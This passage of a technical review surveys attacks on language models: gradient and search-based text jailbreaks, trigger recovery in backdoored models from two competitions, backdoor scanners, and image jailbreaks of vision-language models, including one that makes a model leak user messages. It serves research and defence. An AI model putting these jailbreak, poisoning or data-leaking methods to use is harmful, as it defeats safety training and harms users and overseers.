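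These attacks largely succeed at the tasks they were built for, and Carlini and colleagues do not blame their designers. The fixed prefix separates the attacker's text from the output, as chat markers do in a conversation. The GPT-2 cases show that, with this text in between, the search can fail even when a working input is known to exist.

### Would random guessing have done better?

Carlini and colleagues do not report how well random guesses would do with the same budget as the attacks. The calculation below is not from their paper. Suppose that one random sequence in a million produces the target, and that someone tries 256,000 independent sequences, the number of queries in a standard GCG run. The chance that at least one of them works is

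$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{256{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.256} \approx 23\%$$

That is about twice ARCA's pass rate. On the same assumptions, about 118,000 guesses would match ARCA and about 31,000 would match GBDA.

The calculation assumes that prevalence means the share of random sequences that work, and that the guesses come from the same distribution as the sequences used to build the cases. It also assumes that the rate is one in a million, which is doubtful. If a target appeared once in a million samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about one in 40 million to one in 180,000. The chance of success with 256,000 guesses could then be from 0.6 to 76 percent. Choosing the rarest output also favours tokens that appeared by luck, so many of the true rates are probably below one in a million. At a rate of one in 2.2 million, guessing would succeed only as often as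 ARCA.

Later work has the same difficulty with rare events. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) calculate that a rate based on about four expected hits has a standard error equal to 48 percent of its value. With one expected hit, the standard error is as large as the rate.

The computation used can't be compared either. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many steps or queries ARCA or GBDA used on these cases, and a guess needs only one forward pass, while ARCA also computes gradients. The calculation therefore can't establish that ARCA was worse than guessing. It does suggest that the cases were not extremely hard, because if one guess in a million succeeds, three million guesses per case would solve 95 percent of them.

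### How far the result carries

Testing an attack on problems known to have a solution is fair only if a realistic search can find one. Carlini and colleagues say that any failure on these cases indicates a flawed attack, since a search over all prompts would succeed, but this is too strong as a general rule. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an imaginary model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Inputs that produce a given hash may exist, but no feasible search would find one, so failing to find one wouldn't show that the attack was flawed. The GPT-2 cases are a fair test because a search of at most a million sequences per prefix created them.

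GPT-2 is also small, has no alignment training, and was tested only on harmless targets. Carlini and colleagues used it because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. They argue that aligned models are harder to attack, so attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to succeed on them. Their chat experiments support the first claim, since ARCA succeeded far more often on GPT-2 than on Vicuna.

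The value of $d$ depends on the problem as well as the attack, so the 11.1 percent pass rate on GPT-2 can't be used to correct the Vicuna result. The GPT-2 targets were deliberately rare, and ARCA succeeded on 61 percent of the LLaMA cases, so its $d$ was at least 0.61 there. If $d$ were 0.111 on Vicuna, ARCA's 8 percent success rate would imply that about 72 percent of the cases had a working input. With a higher $d$, the true share would be lower, and it could be close to 8 percent.

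For the same reason, a known-answer test can show that an attack is weak, but not that an aligned model has a harmful input. Alignment training might have removed such inputs from Vicuna even if ARCA is a poor way to find them, so Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that harmful text inputs exist.

### Known-answer tests since 2023

Carlini and colleagues wanted future text attacks to pass their tests "at a minimum" before anyone considered them reliable. Nobody appears to have published results from testing a later attack on the same GPT-2 cases.

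*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) describes a very similar task, but its problems aren't guaranteed to have a solution. Its algorithm places up to ten tokens in front of a Wikipedia passage to make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. It uses GCG for prompts of four or more tokens and a simpler search for shorter ones. On the open model Falcon-7B, it succeeded 97 percent of the time when the target was the passage's actual next token, and at least 89 percent when the target was among the model's 75 most likely next tokens. When targets were drawn evenly from the model's full ranking of tokens by likelihood, it succeeded 46 percent of the time.

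The remaining 54 percent could be failures of the search or targets that no ten-token prompt can reach. The paper proves that, in a single attention layer (the part of the network that combines information from different tokens), a limited number of added tokens cannot produce certain outputs. The proof does not cover a whole language model, but it is a reason not to assume that every target has a solution. These results cannot be compared directly with ARCA's 11.1 percent, because the models and the rarity of the targets differ.

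Wu and Hilton built a benchmark much closer to the GPT-2 cases. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input kind, then selected next tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method could make roughly 65,000 model calls to estimate how often a token appears. One method, adapted from GCG, uses the gradient to propose token swaps, accepts or rejects them at random, and corrects its estimate for having searched where the target is more likely.

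Plain random sampling with that budget has a 48 percent chance of producing the most common of these targets at least once, and less than a 0.01 percent chance of producing the rarest. The GCG-based method gave clearly better estimates than random sampling and was the best method on the four-layer model. So gradients can help with rare outputs, at least in models far smaller than any chat model. But Parulekar and Liu, who reused the benchmark, reported that searches over tokens often found no working input for the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero. Those zeros are errors, since every target had appeared in the random sample. Both papers score the accuracy of the estimates, so neither gives a pass rate like ARCA's.

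Parulekar and Liu avoid the token search by working with the model's internal activations, which are continuous. Their method rarely returns an estimate of zero, but they acknowledge that an extreme activation may not correspond to any text. The method can help estimate how often a rare output occurs even if it doesn't produce an input that someone could type.

Image generators also provide problems with a known solution, because each generated image was made from a prompt. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) compares discrete optimizers, including GCG, on recovering these prompts. A simple image-captioning program often did better than the optimizers, although nobody had trained it to recover prompts.

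Most comparisons of text attacks still use problems that aren't known to have a solution. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked HotFlip significantly below every other optimizer they tested on jailbreaks, with GBDA and PEZ also near the bottom. This ranking identifies the better attacks, but even the best one could miss most of the inputs that would jailbreak the model. Other researchers have trained models to respond to planted triggers, or tested whether attacks could make a model output random token sequences.

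In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) used two published methods to fine-tune three open chat models to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Ordinary GCG almost never succeeded against the resulting models. Yang and colleagues instead found a suffix that worked on an early version of a model, saved before the fine-tuning had taken full effect. They used that suffix as the starting point for attacking the next saved version, and continued until they reached the finished model.

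This raised GCG's success rate from near zero to as much as 96 percent against SecAlign, one of the two defences tested. The same procedure raised the success rate of BEAST, which uses a different search method, from 0 to 80 percent. Where it succeeded, there was a working suffix that the ordinary attack had missed. Unlike the GPT-2 cases, these were not known to have a solution until a stronger attack found one, so they provide no evidence about the cases that both attacks missed.

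Real attackers would not normally have the saved versions, but Yang and colleagues found that an attacker with the weights of the original and defended models could approximate them by blending the two. The attack requires more computation than one ordinary GCG run because it runs GCG on several versions of the model. The result shows that a weak search can make a defended chat model look robust to injected instructions. It does not measure how well models refuse harmful requests, because the attack in the main experiment only had to make the model begin its reply with a particular harmless word.

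## Recovering triggers planted in poisoned models

Creating test cases with known answers by brute force is practical only for small models such as GPT-2. For larger models, researchers can plant a trojan, or backdoor, by training the model to react in a chosen way whenever a secret trigger string appears in the prompt. They then challenge others to recover the string. They can check that the planted string works, so every case has at least one known solution.

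In two public competitions, participants tried to recover triggers planted in poisoned language models. They became very good at finding strings with the same effect as the planted triggers, but they rarely found the triggers themselves.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The organisers fine-tuned two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on 1,000 pairs of trigger and target, with ten triggers for each of 100 targets. Some triggers were harmless sentences, and some targets were damaging computer commands. Competitors received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to supply triggers for the other 80.

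Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. Both use BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share, which runs from 0 to 1. If the model writes $G_i$ in response to submitted string $i$, and the target is $T_i$, output success is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{BLEU}(G_i, T_i)$$

Recall measures whether the submitted strings resemble the planted ones. For a target with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted strings $X$, it is

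$$\frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \mathrm{BLEU}(x, y)$$

averaged over all targets. Maloyan and colleagues report both scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

| Attack | Output success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers (Wallace and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
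| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

An exact match scores 1, so an output success of 0.068 means at most 6.8 percent of the strings produced their target exactly. Four of the attacks therefore missed nearly all the known solutions, just as ARCA and GBDA had missed most of the known solutions on GPT-2. The winning team used GCG, one of those four attacks, and succeeded almost every time.

In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) explain how they recovered the planted triggers. The organisers had trained the models so that standard optimizers such as PEZ and GCG would not find triggers easily. Straznickas and colleagues tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17 on one GPU, and changed its loss. Anyone who had run only the published version of GCG might have concluded that the organisers'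 training worked.

The usual target-string loss adds up the losses of all the target's tokens, but a single unlikely token is enough to spoil the output. Suppose a target has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.95 and one with 0.05. Raising the nine to 0.99 lowers the usual loss by 0.37. Raising the weak token to 0.07 lowers it by only 0.34, although the weak token is the one that needs to improve. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ of a target with $H$ tokens, the team's version is

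$$\frac{1}{\omega} \log\Big(\frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{\omega \ell_i}\Big)$$

A large $\omega$ makes this close to the loss on the least likely token. Even with $\omega = 1$, improving the nine likely tokens now gains 0.01, while improving the unlikely one gains 0.22.

The competition also helped the team by revealing triggers for other targets. Searches that started from a revealed trigger for an unrelated target often finished much faster than searches from random text, sometimes within three steps, though the team doesn't know why. Fine-tuning had also taught the model to write these 100 targets, which may have made them easier to produce than a string the model had never seen. Maloyan and colleagues add that most competitors came close to full output success, some with simple evolutionary algorithms that used no gradients. The score of 0.987 therefore shows how much a better set-up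 can improve an attack, but it is not an estimate of how often GCG finds existing jailbreaks in an ordinary chat model.

### Why the planted strings stayed hidden

A recall of 0.167 is hardly better than guessing. Maloyan and colleagues report that random sentences in the style of the revealed triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 because they share words with the planted ones. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts this baseline at about 0.14. Straznickas and colleagues write that nobody correctly identified the planted triggers.

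Maloyan and colleagues tested whether an optimizer would be likely to stop at a planted trigger. They started GCG at the known triggers and let it look for improvements. In the smaller model of the final round, about 33 percent of the planted triggers were local optima, meaning that GCG found no better string nearby, compared with only 5.5 percent in the practice round. From most planted triggers, the search soon moved to a different string that made the target more likely. They also tried several other loss functions, but none singled out the planted strings.

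Many strings produce each target, most of which nobody planted, and the loss does not favor the planted ones. This explains the low recall better than the enormous number of possible triggers, to which Maloyan attributes it. The number of triggers cannot be the whole explanation, because optimizers found working strings among the same possibilities. A search that finds a working string other than the planted one has still succeeded as an attack.

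Output success is therefore the measure of an attack's strength. It is also closer than recall to the GPT-2 test, which counted any text that produced the target. Recall matters to an auditor who wants to know which phrase an attacker would use, perhaps to look for it in user messages or the training data. Finding some string that works is weaker evidence of poisoning, since optimized strings can also force unwanted outputs from an unpoisoned model.

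Real auditors would have a harder task than the competitors. Straznickas and colleagues point out that auditors would not normally have the list of bad outputs, any of the triggers, or the model as it was before the poisoning. They think it is probably much easier to detect that someone has tampered with a model than to recover the exact trigger, but the competition did not focus on detection.

### Five poisoned Llama-2 models

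A second competition, at the SaTML conference in 2024, ranked strings only by their effect. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers trained five copies of Llama-2 7B to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string, different for each copy, followed the request. To plant each string, they added it to a quarter of the training requests and marked the harmful reply as the better one.

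Competitors submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added it to every request in a private test set, and a separate model scored the safety of the replies. The total is the sum of the five average scores, and a lower total means more harmful replies. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who won, later scored the leading entries again:

| String added to the requests | Total score |
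|---|---|
| None | 12.66 |
| Third place | −19.89 |
| Second place | −29.21 |
| Winner | −30.22 |
| Planted triggers | −37.48 |

The winning strings closed about 86 percent of the gap between no trigger and the planted triggers, and one model accounted for more than three quarters of the remaining gap. The official totals were 12.049 with no trigger, −33.414 for the winner and −37.733 for the planted triggers. The winner's official entry used gradients for some models, while the version in the table used only random search.

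Much of the credit belongs to information that had nothing to do with the search. All five models started from the same base model, and the tokens of a planted string appeared unusually often in one model's training. Andriushchenko and colleagues expected this to move those tokens' embeddings further than usual. They compared the model under attack with each of its four siblings, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four lists:

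$$\mathrm{cand}(M_r) = \bigcap_{s \neq r} \text{top-}1000(M_r, M_s)$$

A sibling's own trigger tokens may stand out in one comparison, but they are unlikely to appear in the other three. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 of the 32,001 tokens in the vocabulary. The next step was a search for five-token strings. The full vocabulary allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ such strings, while 62 tokens allow about $9 \times 10^{8}$. For the model that accounted for most of the gap, the comparison left 480 tokens, or about $3 \times 10^{13}$ strings.

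The runner-up also compared embeddings. The third-placed team instead combined a genetic algorithm with GCG, and its strings worked on four models but barely changed the score of the fifth. This suggests that comparing embeddings helped a great deal, though the teams differed in other ways, and the third-placed team had its own outside help from an earlier poisoned model's harmful replies. Rando and colleagues note that an auditor is unlikely to have several sibling models with different triggers.

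The results for one model show how the two scores of the earlier challenge differ. The runner-up recovered the planted string exactly, which scored −5.184. The winner's official entry, found with the help of gradients, was a stronger attack at −7.089, but it shared no tokens with the planted string and so would have had a recall of zero. The fifth-placed team's entry for the same model also beat the planted string, at −6.019, but no submission did so on the other four models. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, and on another model the runner-up recovered everything but the final punctuation mark after guessing some missing pieces of English words by hand.

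### Search and other traces in recent work

Search can still recover planted triggers when the model has only a few possible answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, start from a list of promising single tokens and extend them one token at a time, looking for a string that makes a model assign the wrong label with unusually high confidence. They report that this reliably recovers the true trigger phrases. Some words point towards a label for ordinary reasons, as "wonderful" does in a film review, so the method gives less credit to candidates whose internal representation resembles that of genuine examples of the label. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a similar search that stops adding tokens when another one brings little improvement.

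For models that write free text, the most successful recent methods use other traces of the poisoning. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, consider a search over the whole vocabulary of a modern language model infeasible. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, takes advantage of the fact that poisoned models often memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often write out a training example, including the trigger.
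2. Collect the fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and rank it by its effects inside the model. With a real trigger, the output usually becomes more predictable and differs sharply from the normal one, and the tokens of the prompt give the trigger little weight in the model's attention layers.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed output and wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often work. In the smallest model they tested for this, single tokens from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the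 time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words can also set off a backdoor.

These results provide little evidence about how strong text optimizers are, because the scanner tests only fragments that the model has already leaked. The scanner also would not help much with jailbreaking an ordinary chat model, which has no poisoned examples to leak.

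In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and saw only weak evidence of memorisation, so even a poisoned model may leak little. Their method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. On two of the SaTML models, it ranked groups of test prompts by relevance to the backdoor, scoring 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.31. The highest-ranked prompts indicate the topic of the trigger or hidden behaviour, but not the exact trigger string.

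Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt that mentions a particular year. They also used the model's internals, and they knew what the backdoor did but not what set it off. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a trigger without running the suspect model. The method ranks tokens by how strongly the changes in the model's early layers act on them, compared with several clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Khilar kept the embeddings fixed in every model, so the embedding comparison that helped win the SaTML competition would have found nothing. The method still ranked a token from the planted trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters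 each.

The method failed against attackers who knew how it worked. When Khilar added the method's measure to the poisoning loss as a penalty, the top-ranked token was wrong for both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength. The backdoors still worked as well as before.

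## What attacks through images show about the language model behind them

Known-answer tests don't show whether aligned models have harmful inputs that a better attack could find. Vision-language models provide another kind of evidence because they pass both pictures and text to an ordinary language model. Carlini and colleagues attacked several of these models through the picture and succeeded every time, although text attacks had mostly failed. They inferred that harmful text inputs exist too, but this inference is much less certain than the result itself.

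### How a picture reaches the language model

The models they attacked join three parts. A vision encoder, often a network called CLIP, turns the picture into lists of numbers that describe its content. A small connecting network converts these lists into vectors of the same length as token embeddings. The language model then reads the vectors, known as soft tokens, together with the embeddings of the user's text. If $x$ is the picture, $I$ the encoder and $W$ the connecting network, the soft tokens are

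$$H = W\big(I(x)\big)$$

In MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels fills 32 token positions.

Text can only reach the language model as rows of the embedding table, but soft tokens can lie between those rows. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of red, green and blue, the best prompt was a point halfway between red and green, where there is no token. A picture may be able to supply such a point.

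Every part of the path from pixel to output is smooth enough to have a useful gradient. The chain rule gives the effect of each pixel on the target-string loss:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_H \mathcal{L}$$

Text and image attacks can both use a backward pass through the language model to compute the gradient with respect to its input embeddings. A text attack must then guess which tokens to swap, while an image attack can carry the gradient back through the image encoder to the pixels. Projected gradient descent can then adjust the pixels, as it does when attacking an image classifier, until the model writes the target phrase or the steps run out.

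Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1, each step changes it by 0.01, and the attacker may change it by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, in total. If darkening the pixel lowers the loss at every step, its value falls to 0.490, 0.480 and 0.470. A fourth step would take it to 0.460, which is past the limit, so the attack sets it to 0.469.

### Success on every model

Carlini and colleagues took toxic phrases and opening conversations from the same collections they used in their text experiments. They started from random pixels, set no limit on how far the image could change, and allowed at most 500 steps.

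| Model | Attack success rate | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4, RLHF | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |

The distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For a 224 by 224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.86 corresponds to a typical change of about half a brightness level out of 255, and 3.91 to about two and a half levels. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the distortions differ only by a factor of about three to five. RLHF made no clear difference to MiniGPT-4, since the average distortions with and without it are close and the distortion varied widely.

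Because the attack could change the image without limit, a success rate of 100 percent would normally show only that the attack works. But the text attacks were unlimited in the same way and still mostly failed. MiniGPT-4 contains Vicuna, the aligned model on which the better text attack succeeded 8 percent of the time. However, the image attack only had to make the model write a phrase of one to three tokens somewhere in its reply, which is much less than a useful answer to a harmful request.

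### One image for many requests

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single image could make a model comply with many requests. They optimized the image to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions. For each instruction, they sampled ten replies from MiniGPT-4 and judged them by hand.

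They also ran a text attack with the same loss, using AutoPrompt's token search to choose 32 tokens, the same number of positions that the image fills.

| Kind of request | Ordinary image | Adversarial image, no limit | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
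| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The image greatly increased compliance even on violence and disinformation, which the 66 sentences did not cover. The text attack took about twelve times as much computation and was weaker in every category. It made the model less likely to comply with requests about violence. The text attack's loss stayed above that of an image whose pixels could change by at most 16/255.

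This comparison of continuous and discrete search is unusually direct because both use the same model, loss and number of positions. But the text attack's loss may be higher either because the token search missed better texts or because no text of 32 tokens can do as well as the image. Qi and colleagues warn that better discrete optimization could narrow the gap.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) used a better text optimizer, GCG, for the comparison. They attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. They optimized each image over many user messages and tested it on new ones. One attack was meant to make the model write an exact sentence, another to make it copy the user's message into an email command, and a third to jailbreak it.

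| Attack | Exact sentence | Leaked message | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Image, changes up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Image, changes up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| GCG, 32 text tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

For jailbreaks, text attacks succeeded almost as often as the best image attacks, at 82 percent compared with 92 percent. These rates come from 100 test requests, so the difference is close to what chance could produce. The text result supports the conjecture that better text attacks would succeed on aligned models, without any inference from images.

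Images had a much larger advantage over GCG text when the attack had to control the output exactly. Part of that advantage comes from the strict scoring, because most replies to the GCG text contained the target sentence but continued with other tokens. GCG never passed the leak test, in which the model had to fill in a template correctly with a different message each time.

The unlimited image jailbroke the model less often than an image with a strict limit. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the unlimited image had overfitted to the target reply, so the model reproduced the compliant opening without answering the request. Smooth gradients make the loss easier to lower without making it a better measure of harm.

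### Attacking only the vision encoder

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, attacked vision-language models without access to the language model. They chose a target picture that showed or named something forbidden, then altered a harmless-looking picture until CLIP gave both nearly the same embedding:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_x \big\| I(x) - I(x_{\text{target}}) \big\|_2$$

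Shayegani and colleagues paired an altered picture with a vague question that contained nothing harmful. Altering the picture took 10 to 15 minutes on one modest GPU. Three people judged the replies. With targets that combined pictures and written words, the attack succeeded 87.0 percent of the time on LLaVA and 63.3 percent on LLaMA Adapter V2. The researchers attribute the lower rate to LLaMA Adapter's poorer understanding of images, not to better safety.

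The attack gives the language model almost the same soft tokens as an undisguised picture of the forbidden subject would, rather than strange vectors to which the model happens to react badly. The model then answers a request that it would probably have refused in writing. The safety training apparently did not cover requests that arrive partly as a picture. That is a serious weakness, but it is little evidence of whether a hostile text exists.

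Shayegani and colleagues also tried to match pictures to CLIP's embeddings of harmful *text*. These attacks succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on both models. CLIP places pictures and captions in separate regions (the modality gap), and the language model may treat an image pushed towards a caption as neither. But CLIP's caption embeddings are not the language model's own token embeddings, so this failure does not measure how far soft tokens are from real ones.

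### From vectors to words

Carlini and colleagues supported their conjecture about text partly with the success of the image attacks. This is their only evidence on whether any input can make an aligned model produce harmful output, and it concerns vectors that a user cannot enter by typing.

Every sequence of $n$ tokens corresponds to some list of $n$ vectors, but most lists of vectors correspond to no tokens. If $V$ is the vocabulary, $d$ the length of an embedding, and $E(t)$ the embeddings of a token sequence $t$, then

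$$\min_{H \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}} \mathcal{L}(H) \;\le\; \min_{t \in V^n} \mathcal{L}\big(E(t)\big)$$

The best soft tokens are therefore at least as effective as the best text of the same length. If a thorough search over soft tokens failed, text would fail too, but when soft tokens succeed, text may still fail. In the three-token example, removing "blue" from the vocabulary would cut the target's probability under the best real token from 37 to 0.03 percent, yet the soft-token attack would be unchanged.

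A recent experiment on text models illustrates the problem. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for suffixes that push a model's internal activations towards German output. With 20 soft tokens in place of 20 real ones, the suffixes succeeded on 97 percent of 30 prompts for Gemma 2 2B and 93 percent for Qwen3 1.7B, after only 150 steps. The discrete search over real tokens did less well, so the paper concludes that this search is a limitation. Real token sequences that work may exist, but the soft-token result alone cannot establish that.

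Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a related result about activation steering, a technique that adds a vector directly to a model's internal state. If $F$ computes the state at position $i$ from the earlier states and the current token $s_i$, steering with a vector $v$ of strength $\lambda$ gives

$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, s_i) + \lambda v$$

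Mishra and colleagues show that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same state as steering does. Prompts of limited length are finite in number, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The researchers therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts.

The same caution applies to image attacks, but the theorem does not refute the conjecture about text. An attacker needs a harmful reply, not an identical internal state, and very different inputs can lead to the same reply. Mishra and colleagues also replaced steered states with the nearest real tokens, and the resulting prompts did not reproduce the steered replies. But rounding to the nearest token is a weak way to search for text, so prompts that would work may still exist.

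Another experiment from *Image Hijacks* shows that a picture can imitate a text's effect on a model without having a similar embedding. Bailey and colleagues could not bring a picture's embedding close enough to that of a text prompt to affect the model. Instead, they optimized a picture to make LLaVA's next-token probabilities match those it gave after a prompt claiming that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. With the best picture, LLaVA answered 85 percent of 20 test questions as if the claim were true, compared with 100 percent with the prompt itself. The conjecture requires the reverse, a text that has the effect of a hostile picture, and the distance between their embeddings does not rule that out.

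Adding vision may also have weakened the model's alignment. LLaVA's developers fine-tuned the language model itself on pictures with text. Bailey and colleagues suspect that this undid some of Llama 2's safety training, because LLaVA complied with 4 percent of harmful requests when they showed it an ordinary photograph. If so, an attack on LLaVA tests a less aligned model than the original Llama 2.

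MiniGPT-4's developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged, and the image attack still succeeded, so damage to the weights cannot be the whole explanation. But Vicuna learned to refuse requests in text, and soft tokens from an image may be unlike anything in that training. In a test by Qi and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the requests about violence even when the image was an ordinary one. Their main comparison did not include a run without an image, so it does not show how much of this compliance was due to the image input.

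### When images become tokens

Some newer models give the language model discrete image tokens instead of continuous values. Meta's Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 vectors and replaces each vector with a token from a fixed list. The language model then reads the image and text as one sequence of tokens. The replacement is a rounding step with no useful gradient, so image attacks are difficult for much the same reason as text attacks.

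Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon by training a small network to imitate the rounding smoothly, the same idea as in the attack on thermometer encoding. One version of the network predicts the image token's embedding directly. The other predicts a probability for each possible image token and passes on the weighted average of their embeddings, much like the mixtures in GBDA.

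With the shortcut in place, the attacks produced harmful answers for 70.0 and 71.3 percent of 80 requests, but the language model was receiving vectors that the real Chameleon never produces. When Rando and colleagues restored the normal rounding, the success rate fell to zero for the embedding version and to 47.5 percent for the probability version. These drops directly measure how much the attacks depended on vectors that don't correspond to real tokens. The probability version handles the rounding step differently, which preserved many of the successes that the embedding version lost.

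The attack's success rate also depended heavily on the temperature, which controls how evenly the second shortcut spreads its probabilities. Under normal rounding, the attack succeeded 47.5 percent of the time at a temperature of 6, but only 7.8 percent at 8 and never at 1 or 10. A researcher who had tried only a temperature of 10 could have concluded that Chameleon's image tokens made it robust.

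Images outperformed text, as the paper reports, only with the shortcut in place. Against the unmodified model, GCG's text succeeded on 51 of the 80 requests (63.8 percent) and the best images on 38. The image attack needed less computation than GCG, by a factor of about 2.6 according to the paper's estimates. It also escaped the perplexity filter, because the adversarial images were slightly more predictable to the model than ordinary ones.

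One result suggests that hostile images and hostile text affect the model in a similar way. Circuit Breakers is a defence, trained only on text, that alters a model's internal representations of harmful content. When Rando and colleagues optimized new attacks against a Chameleon model protected by it, images succeeded at most 3.8 percent of the time, even with the shortcut, and the text attack GCG succeeded 10.0 percent of the time. If images exploited a weakness unrelated to text, the defence should have helped much less against them. However, the attacks kept their original loss, so an attack designed for this defence may succeed more often.

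### Images that work on only one model

If hostile images exploited a general weakness of language models, we might expect an image built for one model to work on others. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. An image optimized against one model always jailbroke that model, usually within 500 optimization steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. It almost never worked on another model, even one with the same language model or vision encoder.

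They then optimized single images against eight models at once. The search took about as many steps as it did for one model. Each image jailbroke all eight models on new requests, but the images still failed on every model outside the group. Bailey and colleagues had found the same on a smaller scale. Their image made two models output an exact sentence in 99.8 and 80.6 percent of cases, but it never worked on a third.

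Only close relatives of the attacked model were vulnerable. Schaeffer and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the replies were. On models with the same starting weights but additional training data, the image raised the score from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60, compared with 87.5 on the attacked model. On a copy of the attacked model trained for two more passes through the same data, the image raised the score only from 30 percent to about 40. An image made by attacking eight close relatives together worked well on another relative, unless the developers had trained the connecting network in a separate first stage.

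That exception suggests that much depends on the connecting network. Two models can contain the same language model and still convert the same picture into quite different soft tokens. A transfer test moves only the pixels from one model to another, so failed transfer does not show that the shared language model would resist the original soft tokens. Failed transfer does mean that the attacks reveal less about language models in general than their success rates suggest.

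Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. With so many adjustable pixels, the optimizer can easily find a solution that depends on the details of one model, and even optimizing against eight models may not prevent this. A short text offers far fewer possibilities. In the Chameleon study, GCG text built for Chameleon raised the success rate on a LLaVA model from 8.8 to as much as 41.3 percent, while images raised it only to 10.0 percent. Text did not transfer reliably either, since another GCG run with more training requests reached only 7.5 percent.

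Transfer also looks better under a looser criterion. Qi and colleagues measured the share of toxic continuations instead of compliance with harmful requests. An image built for MiniGPT-4 raised that share from 34.2 to 57.5 percent on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, but only from 9.2 to 17.9 percent on LLaVA. For each pair of models, they reported the result for the strongest of several images.

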